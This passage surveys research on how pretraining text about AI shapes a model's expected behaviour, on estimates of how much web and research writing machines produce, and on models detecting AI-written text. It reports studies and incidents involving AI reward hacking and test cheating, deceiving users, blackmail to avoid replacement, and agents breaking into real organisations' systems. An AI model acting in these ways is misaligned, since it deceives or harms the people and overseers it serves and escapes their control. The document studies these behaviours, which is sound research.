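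The small effect of the misaligned documents is misleading. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the last 1% or so of base training, the misaligned share rose to 73.5% on the main questions and 68% on the held-out ones. The model that read them throughout training saw about ten times as many synthetic tokens, but its misaligned share fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading the same kind of document. The team has no clear explanation for this. The timing of a model's reading about misaligned AI may therefore matter as much as the amount.

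A user can't use 45% as the share of misaligned AI authors in the earlier calculation, because the questions are meant to make misaligned answers tempting and a model that answered at random would score 50%. The differences between the models' scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Filtering also removes information about AI, which doesn't teach a model to predict good behaviour. On a separate personality test, the filtered base model scored higher on negative traits such as psychopathy than the unfiltered one. The team thinks the filtered model had learned too little about how an AI behaves and so answered closer to chance.

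There is some evidence that the main test measures something real. When the researchers trained the models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, their misaligned share on the test rose substantially. This happened in all four conditions, so a better prior gave no protection against that kind of training. The other main weakness is that the team trained each model only once. The standard errors of one or two points cover changes in the wording of prompts, but not variation between training runs.

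### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed the gaps between the models, but the model trained with aligned documents still made the fewest misaligned choices. With an added instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code didn't undo the differences.

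Surprisingly, the model that read misaligned documents throughout training ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the documents only at the end of base training, the model stayed worse after post-training and chose the misaligned option 46% of the time.

Adding the sentence "You are an AI assistant" raised the post-trained unfiltered model's share of misaligned answers from 35% to 41% on the main questions and from 29% to 39% on the held-out ones. It made almost no difference for the filtered model. This fits the idea that the label leads a model to draw on whatever it has read about AI systems. The comparison only approximates the effect of naming an AI as the character, because post-training had already taught both models to answer as an assistant.

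### A larger model and more realistic tests

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) repeats part of this work on a much more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one version of the model on 230,000 of the misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues, another on the same number of aligned documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. It left out its usual safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

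On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned option much more often. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on most of seven chat tests. The tests included conversations chosen because they tend to make ChatGPT deceive its user, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. The version trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the version trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment at all may have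 mattered more than how the AI in them behaved.

OpenAI also tested the model as an agent, for example on coding problems that it can pass only by cheating. The three versions had similar average scores. On some of these tests, the version trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents, and the researchers have no good explanation. They add that 340 million tokens per version may have been too few, that inserting the documents earlier might work better, and that such documents could make a model better at noticing tests without improving its behavior.

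This is good evidence that fiction about AI has a limited effect on assistants that have had extensive reasoning training. It is weaker evidence about predictors, because that training turns a model into something other than a predictor. Someone working with a base model should give more weight to the results from Tice and colleagues, even though their models were small.

### An author that the model infers to be superhuman

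Neither study gave a model work too good for any person, let it infer the author, and measured how that author behaved, which is the case that matters most for exceptional requests. Tice and colleagues told their base models that they were an AI, and OpenAI tested post-trained models. The alignment prior for an author inferred from the work could differ greatly from the one for "an AI assistant".

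*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Hubinger noted in 2025 that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because what they learned in pretraining about such systems appears far more negative. This is an informed guess, and a fairly simple experiment could check it. Researchers could put the same scenario questions to a base model after three kinds of text, such as an ordinary chatbot's answer, an outstanding human paper, and a result beyond any known author. If the share of misaligned answers rose with the quality of the text, that would indicate that the model does infer a misaligned author from better work.

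Some evidence suggests that a model can infer a whole character from indirect clues. Zershaaneh Qureshi writes, in a summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, that a model can combine training examples that each look harmless with its knowledge from pretraining to arrive at a much broader character or worldview. Evans currently guesses that models produce most sophisticated behaviour through characters of this kind.

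*Alignment midtraining for animals* also describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. Models that had learned to cheat became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers added documents that broke the conceptual link between cheating and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. The models had apparently been treating cheating as a sign of what sort of AI they were, and the documents changed what they inferred from it. Superhuman skill could be a similar sign, and what a model infers from it would depend on what the model has read about superhuman systems.

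It is hard to tell what a model will infer by reading its training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions about which failures would follow from training 17 models on 32 datasets. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked for forecasts, but the researchers' own method did well above chance. Removing the examples it flagged made models more aligned on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. That work concerns fine-tuning, where the datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus. For now, testing the trained model is a better guide to its alignment prior than inspecting its data.

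### True accounts of misbehaving AI

Until recently, most of what a model could read about AI systems attacking people or institutions was fiction, forecasting or staged tests. Events in 2026 have added reports of real attacks. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

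A predictor whose training data runs past these dates will learn that real AI systems sometimes do such things. These reports may change its expectations more than novels do. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with well-behaved AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it helped much less than their short, factual-looking documents. They suggest that fiction helped less because much of its text is plot and scenery. The factual-looking documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which could explain the difference instead. If the first explanation is right and also holds for bad behaviour, an incident report that describes the agents' actions step by step would have a strong effect.

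Not all of the reports suggest a hostile author, though. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. That is misaligned behaviour, but it is closer to cheating on an exam than to writing false research to manipulate its readers. A predictor that learned mostly from such cases might predict that a strong AI author would cut corners, and a user would then need to check the output for faked results as well as for deliberate manipulation. Developers could filter the reports out of the training data, but the predictor would then predict better behaviour from AI systems than they have shown.

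## Measuring how much of the web and the research literature machines wrote

The odds calculation needs a base rate for the kind of document requested. Most machine-written text is unlabeled, so researchers estimate its share by running a detector (a tool that classifies text as human-written or machine-written) on a sample of documents. Recent estimates for the web range from 10% to 50%. The researchers mostly counted different things, so a user has to choose the estimate that fits the request.

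The biggest difference is between the stock, which is every page online at a given moment, and the flow, which is what people and machines have newly published. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. As The Next Web (2026) explains, an average over all pages therefore understates how much new writing machines produce.

If a prompt gives no date, the machine-written share of all existing pages (the stock) is the better guide to how likely the predictor is to expect an AI author, because the predictor learned from old and new pages together. The machine-written share of newly published pages (the flow) is more useful when the prompt describes a document from 2026, because a good predictor would compare it with others from that year.

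### Correcting a count for detector mistakes

A detector misses some machine text and flags some human text by mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of machine text that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human text that it wrongly flags. A researcher who knows both can correct a count with a standard formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

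If a detector flags 18% of a sample, catches 72% of machine text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, the true machine-written share is (18 − 4.5) ÷ (72 − 4.5), or 20%. In 100 pages, 20 of them machine-written, the detector would on average catch 14.4 of the machine pages and wrongly flag 3.6 of the 80 human pages, for a total of 18.

With these error rates, an uncorrected count is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above. The error is proportionally largest when machine text is rare. If AI systems wrote only 1% of the documents, the detector would flag about 5%, and people would have written most of those.

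A detector's false-positive rate has to be measured on human text of the same kind as the text being studied. Researchers usually take pages from before capable language models were common and count every flag on them as a mistake. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for a free detector, Open Pangram, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of old English pages on .edu sites, 5.2% of those on .com sites, and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language.

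Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of the machine text on the web. Researchers instead use text they know came from AI systems, often systems that are a few years old.

### About a quarter of crawled pages

Visokay and colleagues have made the most thorough estimate of how much of the existing web machines wrote. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. Developers train many language models on text from this archive, so it is a good source for estimating a predictor's base rate of AI authorship.

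A simple random sample would contain few pages from the most prominent sites, so the team sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher when many well-linked sites link to a site. They took every site in the top tier, about 900 per snapshot, and a random sample of the others, then weighted the results to match the whole archive. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded about 42% of pages.

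The team ran Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, on every page. On pages with English text they also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. They estimated false-positive rates from the 30 snapshots from before 2022, and sensitivities from collections of known machine text. To check that flags on the old pages were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of those pages. It flagged only 2, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

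The corrected estimate for August 2026 is that 23.6% of pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was rising by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It varied a great deal by kind of page:

| Kind of page, August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
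| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |

The most central sites include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. The two least central tiers consist mostly of personal sites, local organisations and small businesses, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. These two tiers held 70.5% of the pages and accounted for 78.8% of the increase since late 2021. The differences between tiers, languages and types of site mostly remained when the team compared otherwise similar pages.

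A single figure for the whole web can therefore badly mislead a user. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of an AI author is about 38% for a .gov page and about 81% for a .com page.

### How far to trust the figure

The team's 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is narrow because they calculated it assuming that their statistical model is right. Fifteen reasonable versions of the model gave results between 22.3% and 24.2%, still a narrow range.

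A larger uncertainty is how often detectors have made mistakes since 2021, because nobody has a set of later web pages that people certainly wrote. If a detector flags more pages each year, machines may be writing more of them, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human text, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. When they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a pilot, the estimated final share ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They regard this as a weakness of the flexible model, because the data cannot separate growth in machine writing from growth in detector errors.

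The estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram because the second detector, Binoculars, contributed little. Binoculars had caught between 36% and 73% of the AI text in English test collections, but it did barely better than chance on the web pages. In the latest snapshots, it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

The figure for pages without English is the least certain. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the known machine text in other languages, and that text came from models from about 2023. The estimated share of these pages written by machines ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of the model.

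Some of the team's other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. They treated all flags on old pages as mistakes, although earlier models had written a little web text before 2022. They also assumed that the two detectors miss different machine texts, but in tests the detectors tended to miss the same ones.

### English pages and recent pages

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

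Of the pages published after the release of ChatGPT, 35% showed signs of AI text. This result and the one for the whole snapshot can both be right if most pages in the snapshot are old. If 29% of the pages were newer than ChatGPT, and 35% of those contained AI text, the overall share would be about 10%. Nobody can directly check how many pages are newer, because only 10–15% carry a publication date. The dated pages are not a random sample, and they may be more likely than others to be news or blog posts.

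With a quality ratio of 10, a base rate of 10% gives a 53% probability of an AI author, and a base rate of 35% gives 84%. Adding a recent date to a request can change which author is more likely, even if the requested quality stays the same.

Bestvater and colleagues did not correct their counts for detector mistakes. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages from before ChatGPT, so false positives can explain only a small part of the 10%. The team also ran a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages. It agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them and flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT, and the share it flagged also rose steadily afterwards. These results make it less likely that growing detector error alone explains the rise Visokay and colleagues reported, although the same company made both detectors.

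Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English websites that the Internet Archive had newly saved in each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. They took one page from each site, so a site with a million machine-written pages counted only once. Each month's sample contained about 10,000 addresses, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. By mid-2025, the Pangram v3 detector classified about 35% of new websites as wholly or partly AI-generated, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

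They also found that AI texts were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human texts were, by their measure, and scored 107% higher for positive tone. Such differences could help a predictor infer from style that an author is an AI.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* samples 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on each article and averaged the results. It counted an article as primarily AI-generated if AI text made up most of it or, for one detector, if the verdict was "AI" or "mixed". The share of primarily AI-generated articles was 36% one year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

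Graphite tested the detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and found false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. It also generated 6,000 articles with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each detector missed less than 2% of them on average. Those articles were unedited, which makes them easier to detect than articles that people have rewritten.

### How the counts fit together

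| Study | Documents counted | What counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, with at least 500 characters of main text | AI-written or AI-edited text, corrected for detector error | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after the release of ChatGPT | The same | July 2026 | 35% |
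| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, one page each | Wholly or partly AI-generated text | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Mostly AI text | Early 2026 | 50% |

Most of these differences arise because the estimates cover different pages. The 35% and 50% figures describe recent text, while the 10% and 24% figures include old pages. The 50% figure covers only articles and lists, which many companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. The 35% figure covers new websites of all kinds and takes one page from each, which limits the effect of bulk publishing.

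The two figures for the stock are harder to reconcile. Both teams ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, but Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 33% of English-only pages. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, where AI writing is less common, and removed menus and similar material before running the detector. They estimate that without these steps the detector would flag 13–19% of English pages. They describe this range as bracketing the 10% figure, but the whole range is above 10%.

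The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently. Visokay and colleagues' setup flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, while the other team's flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. The stricter setup probably also misses more machine text, so without a correction for those misses, 10% is best read as a low estimate of the share of English pages that contain AI text.

The machine-written share of all web pages can also rise while the machine-written share of new pages stays level. Suppose websites replace a quarter of their pages each year and machines write half of the new ones. If machines wrote 10% of all pages at the start, that share rises to 20% after one year and 27.5% after two, and approaches 50% over time. Growth slows each year in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that actual growth had sped up. This suggests that AI text is still spreading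 in places that Graphite did not count, such as business pages, or that people are using AI to edit more of what they write.

Graphite, a company that advises publishers on search, guesses that the share of AI articles levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search results. If it is right, the share could rise again once search engines rank them higher.

### Counting AI text in research papers

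A request for a scientific result implies an author who publishes papers, so research writing needs its own base rate of AI authorship. Two methods estimate the share of AI-modified writing in a collection without classifying individual documents.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers. Kobak and colleagues counted how many abstracts contained each word in each year, then used the years before ChatGPT to project how common each word would otherwise have been in 2024. Some words, such as "delves", were far more common than projected. If 20% of abstracts contain at least one such word and the projection is 7%, AI probably affected at least 13% of the abstracts.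 This is a minimum because an AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

The method depends on knowing which words AI systems overuse, and those words change over time. Bestvater and colleagues tracked a list of typical AI words on recent web pages. The frequency of the listed words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28 in late 2025, then fell to 26 in early 2026, while the share of .com pages that the detector flagged kept rising. Authors can also learn to avoid words that readers associate with AI, and people may adopt these words without using AI.

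Liang and colleagues treated a collection as a mixture of human and AI writing. They first measured how often words occur in text from before ChatGPT and in text that they generated with a language model. The frequency of a word in a new collection should then be:

observed frequency = (1 − AI share) × human frequency + AI share × AI frequency

If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new collection, the AI share of that collection is 25%. The researchers combined many words and found the share that best fit all their frequencies. This calculation estimates the share for the whole collection and corrects for detector error. The estimate can be wrong if the AI text people actually use differs from the text the researchers generated.

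In *Monitoring AI-modified content at scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues applied this to peer reviews and estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences held after the release of ChatGPT. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), they estimated that by September 2024 the share was up to 22% in computer science papers and 9% in mathematics papers.

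More recent work tends to use detectors and correct for their errors. In *The AI review lottery*, Russo and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, and subtracted its false-positive rate. They concluded that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews. In *LLM-generated or human-written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) combined a mixture estimate with corrected detector labels for recent papers on the preprint server arXiv.

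The figures above mostly describe writing from 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and the web figures have more than doubled since January 2025, so the shares in research writing are probably higher in 2026. The gap between fields may have changed too, so a recent sample from a particular field would give a better base rate for that field.

### Editing and authorship

A researcher may have an AI correct a paper's English, or write the whole paper and come up with its ideas. Most of the counts above include both kinds of paper. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of texts that people wrote with a language model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. In the same set, some detectors flagged a quarter or more of the texts in which the AI's share was less than a quarter. The number of AI-edited papers in a count can therefore depend on which detector is used.

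AI editing affects what a predictor can infer about a paper's author from its style, but what it can infer from the paper's quality depends on who had the ideas. A paper with a brilliant human proof and AI-polished English is evidence that people can produce such proofs. So if AI has modified 22% of the text in a field's papers, a user should not use 22% in the odds calculation as the share of results that AI systems found.

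The articles that Graphite studied seem to be more clearly either AI-written or human-written. Pangram classified only 1.9% of them as containing AI-assisted text, and GPTZero classified 6.4% as mixed. But Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had rewritten, so these shares may be too low. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that people also use AI for outlining, drafting and rewriting, which makes the division between AI and human articles less clear than Graphite's chart suggests.

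Researchers probably use AI more often to edit papers than to generate their content, because a paper needs results and many researchers write in a second language. The share of papers whose content came from an AI is therefore likely to be well below the share that an AI modified, though it may be rising quickly in fields where AI systems can now do the research.

### Results that came from an AI

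Mathematics is the clearest case. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model supplied both the mathematics and the wording. Many include a proof that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

The 722 manuscripts are a small part of all mathematics. If people wrote 50,000 mathematics papers in a year, for example, the manuscripts would raise the AI share of the total by only about 1.4 percentage points, which would be hard to see in a detector-based count of all papers.

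The manuscripts could make up a much larger share of exceptional results. Suppose that 200 of the human papers and 50 of the manuscripts meet the standard that a prompt describes. AI systems then wrote 20% of the papers at that standard, although they wrote 1.4% of the total. If the user raises the standard until only 50 human papers and 40 manuscripts meet it, the share is 44%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet published a ranking of the manuscripts against human work. But the example shows why a user who wants an exceptional proof should consider the share of exceptional proofs that AI systems wrote, not their share of all papers.

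The manuscripts also identify their author as an AI, so a predictor trained on them can connect strong mathematics with AI without a detector. A predictor whose training data ends before October 2026 has not been trained on them and may still treat a human as the usual author of a difficult proof. The same prompt could therefore lead an older model to predict a human author and a newer one to predict an AI author, as in the chess example.

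The collection of AI-written proofs makes an AI author more likely, but it may also lower the chance that such an author is hostile. Before, a predictor that met an impossibly good proof had few known AIs to attribute it to. Now it can attribute the proof to a company's research model, which people run and whose work they check. This helps a user who asks for a mathematical proof more than one who asks for a solution to the alignment problem, since no comparable collection shows AI systems solving that problem.

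### From a page count to a predictor's base rate

The share of pages containing AI text can differ a lot between a predictor's training data and the web, partly because developers often combine snapshots from several years. Working backwards from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report gives a share of about 2% in early 2023, 11% in January 2025 and 24% in August 2026. In a training set with equal amounts from these three snapshots, about 12% of pages would contain AI text.

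Filtering can raise or lower the share. A developer who keeps only long English pages would probably get a share above 24%, because long pages and English pages contain more AI text than average. A developer who prefers government and university sites would get a much lower share. Long pages also contain most of the words, so the share of words on pages with AI text is probably closer to 30%, although people wrote some of those words.

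Developers also add books, code and licensed material, and they may repeat sources they consider good. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind logins, material inside apps, and sites that block its crawler, so it misses much of social media. A developer who knows the mix can calculate the base rate from the share of machine-written text in each source. Outsiders usually cannot, so they have to treat the published web figures as a rough starting point.

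A page count also doesn't give the share of AI text among the best texts. The share of pages with AI text is 11.6% on the most central sites and 23.6% overall, so a page with AI text is about 0.4 times as likely as a human page to appear on one of those sites. Prominence is a crude measure of quality, because the most central sites include platforms that host all sorts of material. If it were a good measure, asking for high-quality web writing would still make a human author more likely. Graphite also reports, from a separate study, that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google's or ChatGPT's results, which fits the same pattern. In mathematics, the pattern may now be the opposite.

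Counts are also least reliable for the most skilled AI authors. Graphite's detectors missed at most 0.4% of the articles by GPT-5, but two of the three missed 3.5% and 4.9% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the error rates depend on which model wrote the text. Publishers can also rewrite a text to hide an AI's part in it. The counts are therefore likely to miss some of the best machine-written text, which matters most when a prompt asks for exceptional work.

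## Testing whether the model can tell machine text from human text

A model can infer from style that an AI wrote a text only if it can tell machine prose from human prose. If it can, it may switch from predicting a human author to predicting an AI author as it reads its own output, even during an ordinary request.

### Whether recognising is easier than writing

Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to be better at recognising its own text than at producing text that passes for real. No reader, including the model itself, could tell a perfect predictor's output from real text. But an actual predictor makes mistakes, and it may detect many of them when it rereads its output.

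There is some evidence that machine-written prose can be told apart from human prose. A model writes one token at a time, so it commits to a proof or a plot before it has worked out the ending. A reader of the finished text can spot the resulting mistakes, such as a proof that assumes its conclusion or a character's sister whose name changes. Common settings also make machine text easier to spot. When the researchers had the base version of davinci, an OpenAI model, always choose the most likely next token, it tended to repeat itself and reproduce memorised passages.

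The researchers allow that generation may be easier than recognition for some classes of problem. Arithmetic probably provides an example, since anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether a given large number has two prime factors or three. A simpler example is a two-line email thanking a colleague, which a model can write well but which contains almost no evidence about its author. Recognition is probably easier for long, structured documents, which are what people want when they ask for exceptional work.

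The predictor may also recognise machine text in the prompt itself, for example when a user has an assistant draft the journal page or news report that sets the scene. Hubinger and colleagues consider screening prompts with a second model that rejects any that look artificial, but that model would have to be as good at spotting them as the predictor. They would rather have a predictor that continues any input as if it had appeared on the internet, whoever wrote it. They expect developers to fix the narrow problem of a model predicting its own output, since such a model is useless as a product, but they see no similar commercial reason to fix a tendency to predict AI systems in general.

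### How well current models recognise machine text

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models from 13 laboratories, released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received the same instructions and one document at a time, with no examples, web access or other tools. It judged separately who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas, estimating the AI share of each from 0 to 1. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as AI. The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and other writing. Ten models judged all 36,427 documents, and all 72 judged a sample of 860.

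Because prose and ideas can each come from a person or an AI, there are four kinds of document. The strictest score is the share of documents on which a model got both labels right, averaged so that each kind counts equally. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Release | Both labels right | Prose right | Ideas right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 | 27% | 55% | 54% |
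| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 59% | 75% | 80% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, open-weight) | October 2026 | 63% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 91% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o did barely better than guessing, so the ability is recent. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with that score. Desai and colleagues think exposure to machine text probably helps too, since models now train on web text that contains a lot of it. They cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026.

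The strongest models almost never mistake human writing for machine writing. On 9,687 English documents that people certainly or almost certainly wrote, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as machine-written, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 0.1%, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Opus 5.5 also flagged 93% of the documents with AI prose, including those that an AI had only edited.

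These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 930 (93 ÷ 0.1), meaning Opus 5.5 is about 930 times as likely to label AI prose machine-written as it is to label human prose that way. With a 1% base rate, that label raises the probability of AI prose to 90%, and with a 24% base rate, to over 99%. If the model labels the document human-written, the probability falls from 24% to about 2%. A predictor that used style this well would put most of its probability on one kind of author after one typical document, which averaged 751 words in this collection.

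The ratio is probably smaller on new text. Desai and colleagues also tested 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026. Opus 5.5 flagged 77% of those that Pangram 4.1 labelled as AI and 3.4% of those it labelled as human, a ratio of about 23. Some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, and nobody independently checked who wrote the articles.

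Memorised test data probably doesn't explain the high scores. On 200 stories that appeared after the training cutoffs of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the main collection's fiction.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is 28 points on the strict score but much smaller when an AI supplied both the ideas and the prose. Kimi K3.1 Pro identified 95% of such text as AI-written, and Claude Fable 5.2 identified 96.5%. A user who runs an open-weight predictor should therefore still expect models of this generation to recognise unedited machine text. Kimi was much worse than Fable at spotting AI prose that expressed a person's ideas (62% against 81%). Some open-weight models also mistake human text for AI text more often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15% of the human documents in the full collection, about 20 times the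 rate for Opus 5.5.

### Ideas and wording

Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what the author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. To test whether models can recognise AI ideas in human wording, they used 50 short stories in which people had retold an AI's ideas in their own words. One ends with a lantern that learns not to confuse greatness with size. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged that this story's ideas were mostly an AI's and its prose mostly a human's. It put the AI share of the ideas at 90%, because of the stock choices and stated moral, and the AI share of the prose at 10%, because of the ungrammatical slips.

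Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 98% of these stories, compared with 64% for Opus 5.5 and 30% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are rough because they come from 50 documents of one kind, but they suggest that rewriting machine text in a human style may leave evidence of its origin. If a user puts an AI's outline into their own words, a strong predictor may still recognize that the ideas came from an AI.

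The models associated AI ideas with explicitly stated themes and morals, and human ideas with precise factual and technical detail. These cues are different from superhuman quality. A brilliant proof is full of precise technical detail, so on these cues alone it would look human-written. A predictor would have to attribute it to an AI for some other reason, such as the proof being too hard for any person to find.

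Recognising machine ideas also depends much more on how the question is asked than recognising machine prose does. On about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly attributed 23% of human ideas to an AI when given a bare question, but only 2% when given definitions and told to list and weigh its evidence. Its overall accuracy on ideas rose from 85% to 97%. For prose, the same changes raised accuracy only from 88% to 90%. Recognising machine prose apparently takes little prompting, so it is more likely than recognising machine ideas to affect a predictor that nobody has asked about authorship.

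### What a date does

Opus 5.5 sometimes uses a date in the text as evidence. In 9.5% of its explanations for documents with human ideas and human prose, it reasons that the text is older than language models. When it reasons this way about a document that has human ideas but AI prose, its accuracy on the prose falls from 80% to 35%.

Another experiment makes it doubtful that an old date fools the model. Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that contained dates and changed every year to 2026. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than running the same prompt twice did. The models may mostly cite the date when explaining verdicts on documents that are hard to judge anyway, such as an old human essay that an AI has lightly polished. The lightest AI edits in the collection changed a median of 2% of the words.

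DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relied on dates much more. Changing the years to 2026 switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to AI and one to human. An old date in a prompt might therefore make a weaker predictor expect a human author but have little effect on a strong one that has several paragraphs of machine prose to read. However, the experiment only removed old dates and never added one to new machine text, which is what a user would do.

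### Which AI the model recognises

If a predictor infers from style that the author is an AI, the kind of AI it infers affects the quality and safety of its output. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the writer without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for at least about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight laboratories, the best score was 35%.

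In their explanations, the three models described consistent habits: GPT models hedge and write in aphorisms, Claude models use dry wit and end quietly, and Gemini models pile up adjectives and invent quotations. The three also attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This fits public reports that some laboratories train their models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation.

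The models almost never named the exact model that wrote a text if it was new. Fable 5.2 named the right model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. A predictor that relies on style is therefore likely to mistake a new system's prose for that of an older, familiar assistant. This supports the forum critics who worry more about a loss of ability than about hostility. The test doesn't show what kind of author a predictor would infer from superhuman quality, because all of the texts were ordinary stories, articles and opinion pieces.

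The paper also asks models to name human authors, which matters for requests that name a person.

### Whether models recognise their own writing

Self-recognition is a narrower ability than detecting machine text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' awareness, defines it as a model identifying its own text from statistical regularities, without remembering writing it. A model with this ability may end up predicting its own output instead of a human author's.

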